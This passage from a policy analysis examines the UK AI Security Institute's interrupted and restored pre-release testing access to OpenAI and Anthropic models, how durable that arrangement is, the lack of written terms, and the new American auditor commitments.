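| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | No | Yes, apparently for alignment |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About 18 November | No | Yes, for cyber skills, 10–13 November |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | About 18 November | No | Unclear |

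These tests do not show whether US-first review has ended. The public record would look the same if American officials had finished reviewing GPT-6.2 Astra before 10 November and AISI had then had the last week before launch to test it.

### Whether the arrangement will last

Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". This was unusually frank for a minister who had announced a success that day. It is consistent with his being "very confident" about the latest models, since he could be sure of the next few tests without being sure of those in 2027.

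In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) reached a similar view in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They noted that access returned after 17 days but concluded that AISI could no longer take it for granted.

A more optimistic reading is that the voluntary system repaired itself. Britain got its access back without a new law or a court case, and faster than either could have provided it. Both companies then let AISI test their next flagship models. Although AISI had published embarrassing findings about both companies since August, neither cut it off for good. The companies also have their own reasons to continue. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, and a developer would rather hear about those from AISI than from an attacker.

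This is a good argument about the relationship between AISI and the companies, which seems to have survived. It is less convincing about the system as a whole, because the companies did not cause the interruption alone and could not end it alone. The White House made a request and later withdrew it, apparently after lobbying by an ally. It could make the same request again at any time, and nothing public suggests the companies would respond differently.

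The interruption also lasted longer than the 17 days between Politico's report of the request and the Telegraph's report of the reversal. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 since 1 September, and its next model with a reported AISI test came out 69 days later. For OpenAI the interruption may have been much smaller, because AISI tested both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra before release and may have missed only the lesser models of 22 September.

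Better models could also bring the American objection back, because a model that can break into a well-defended network for $50 makes the White House's security argument stronger than it was in September. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that the AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. Washington could take this as a reason to limit the number of places that hold an unreleased model, although Irving was criticising the companies' security, not AISI's.

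### Written terms

None of the October reports describes a written agreement. Stan calls the arrangement a "deal" but mentions no terms, and Narayan spoke only of an "outcome". No report mentions a new commitment by OpenAI or Anthropic to give AISI a minimum number of days with each model, or by the White House to give notice before objecting again. As far as the public can tell, Britain still relies on the same non-binding memoranda, and the same unpublished agreements between AISI and the companies, as before the request.

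Butcher wrote that Narayan planned amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would tighten the rules on reporting AI-related security breaches. But those rules apply to companies that run critical national infrastructure, and they would not require a developer to give AISI a model.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI make itself useful in ways that depend less on access to unreleased models. Other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests. AISI could also help set requirements for private British testing firms, which the national accreditation service would then certify. They acknowledge that this would go beyond AISI's current remit and need a political decision. Such work would make AISI more resilient if it lost access again, but would not have produced the November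 results, which required access to GPT-6.2 Astra.

### The American auditors

The commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies made in Washington give AISI no role. Reuters reported that the auditors are due by the end of December 2026, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls by 31 January 2027.

An auditor would typically check whether a company follows its own procedures, such as whether the right people approved a launch, while AISI tries to find out what the model can do. Auditors therefore can't replace AISI, because a company could pass its audit and still release a model that attacks third parties in a cyber test.

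The January standards could still affect AISI's access indirectly. If they require outside testing before release and accept AISI's tests, developers will have another reason to send it their models. If they recognise only American testers, a company short of time before a launch may decide to skip AISI's tests.
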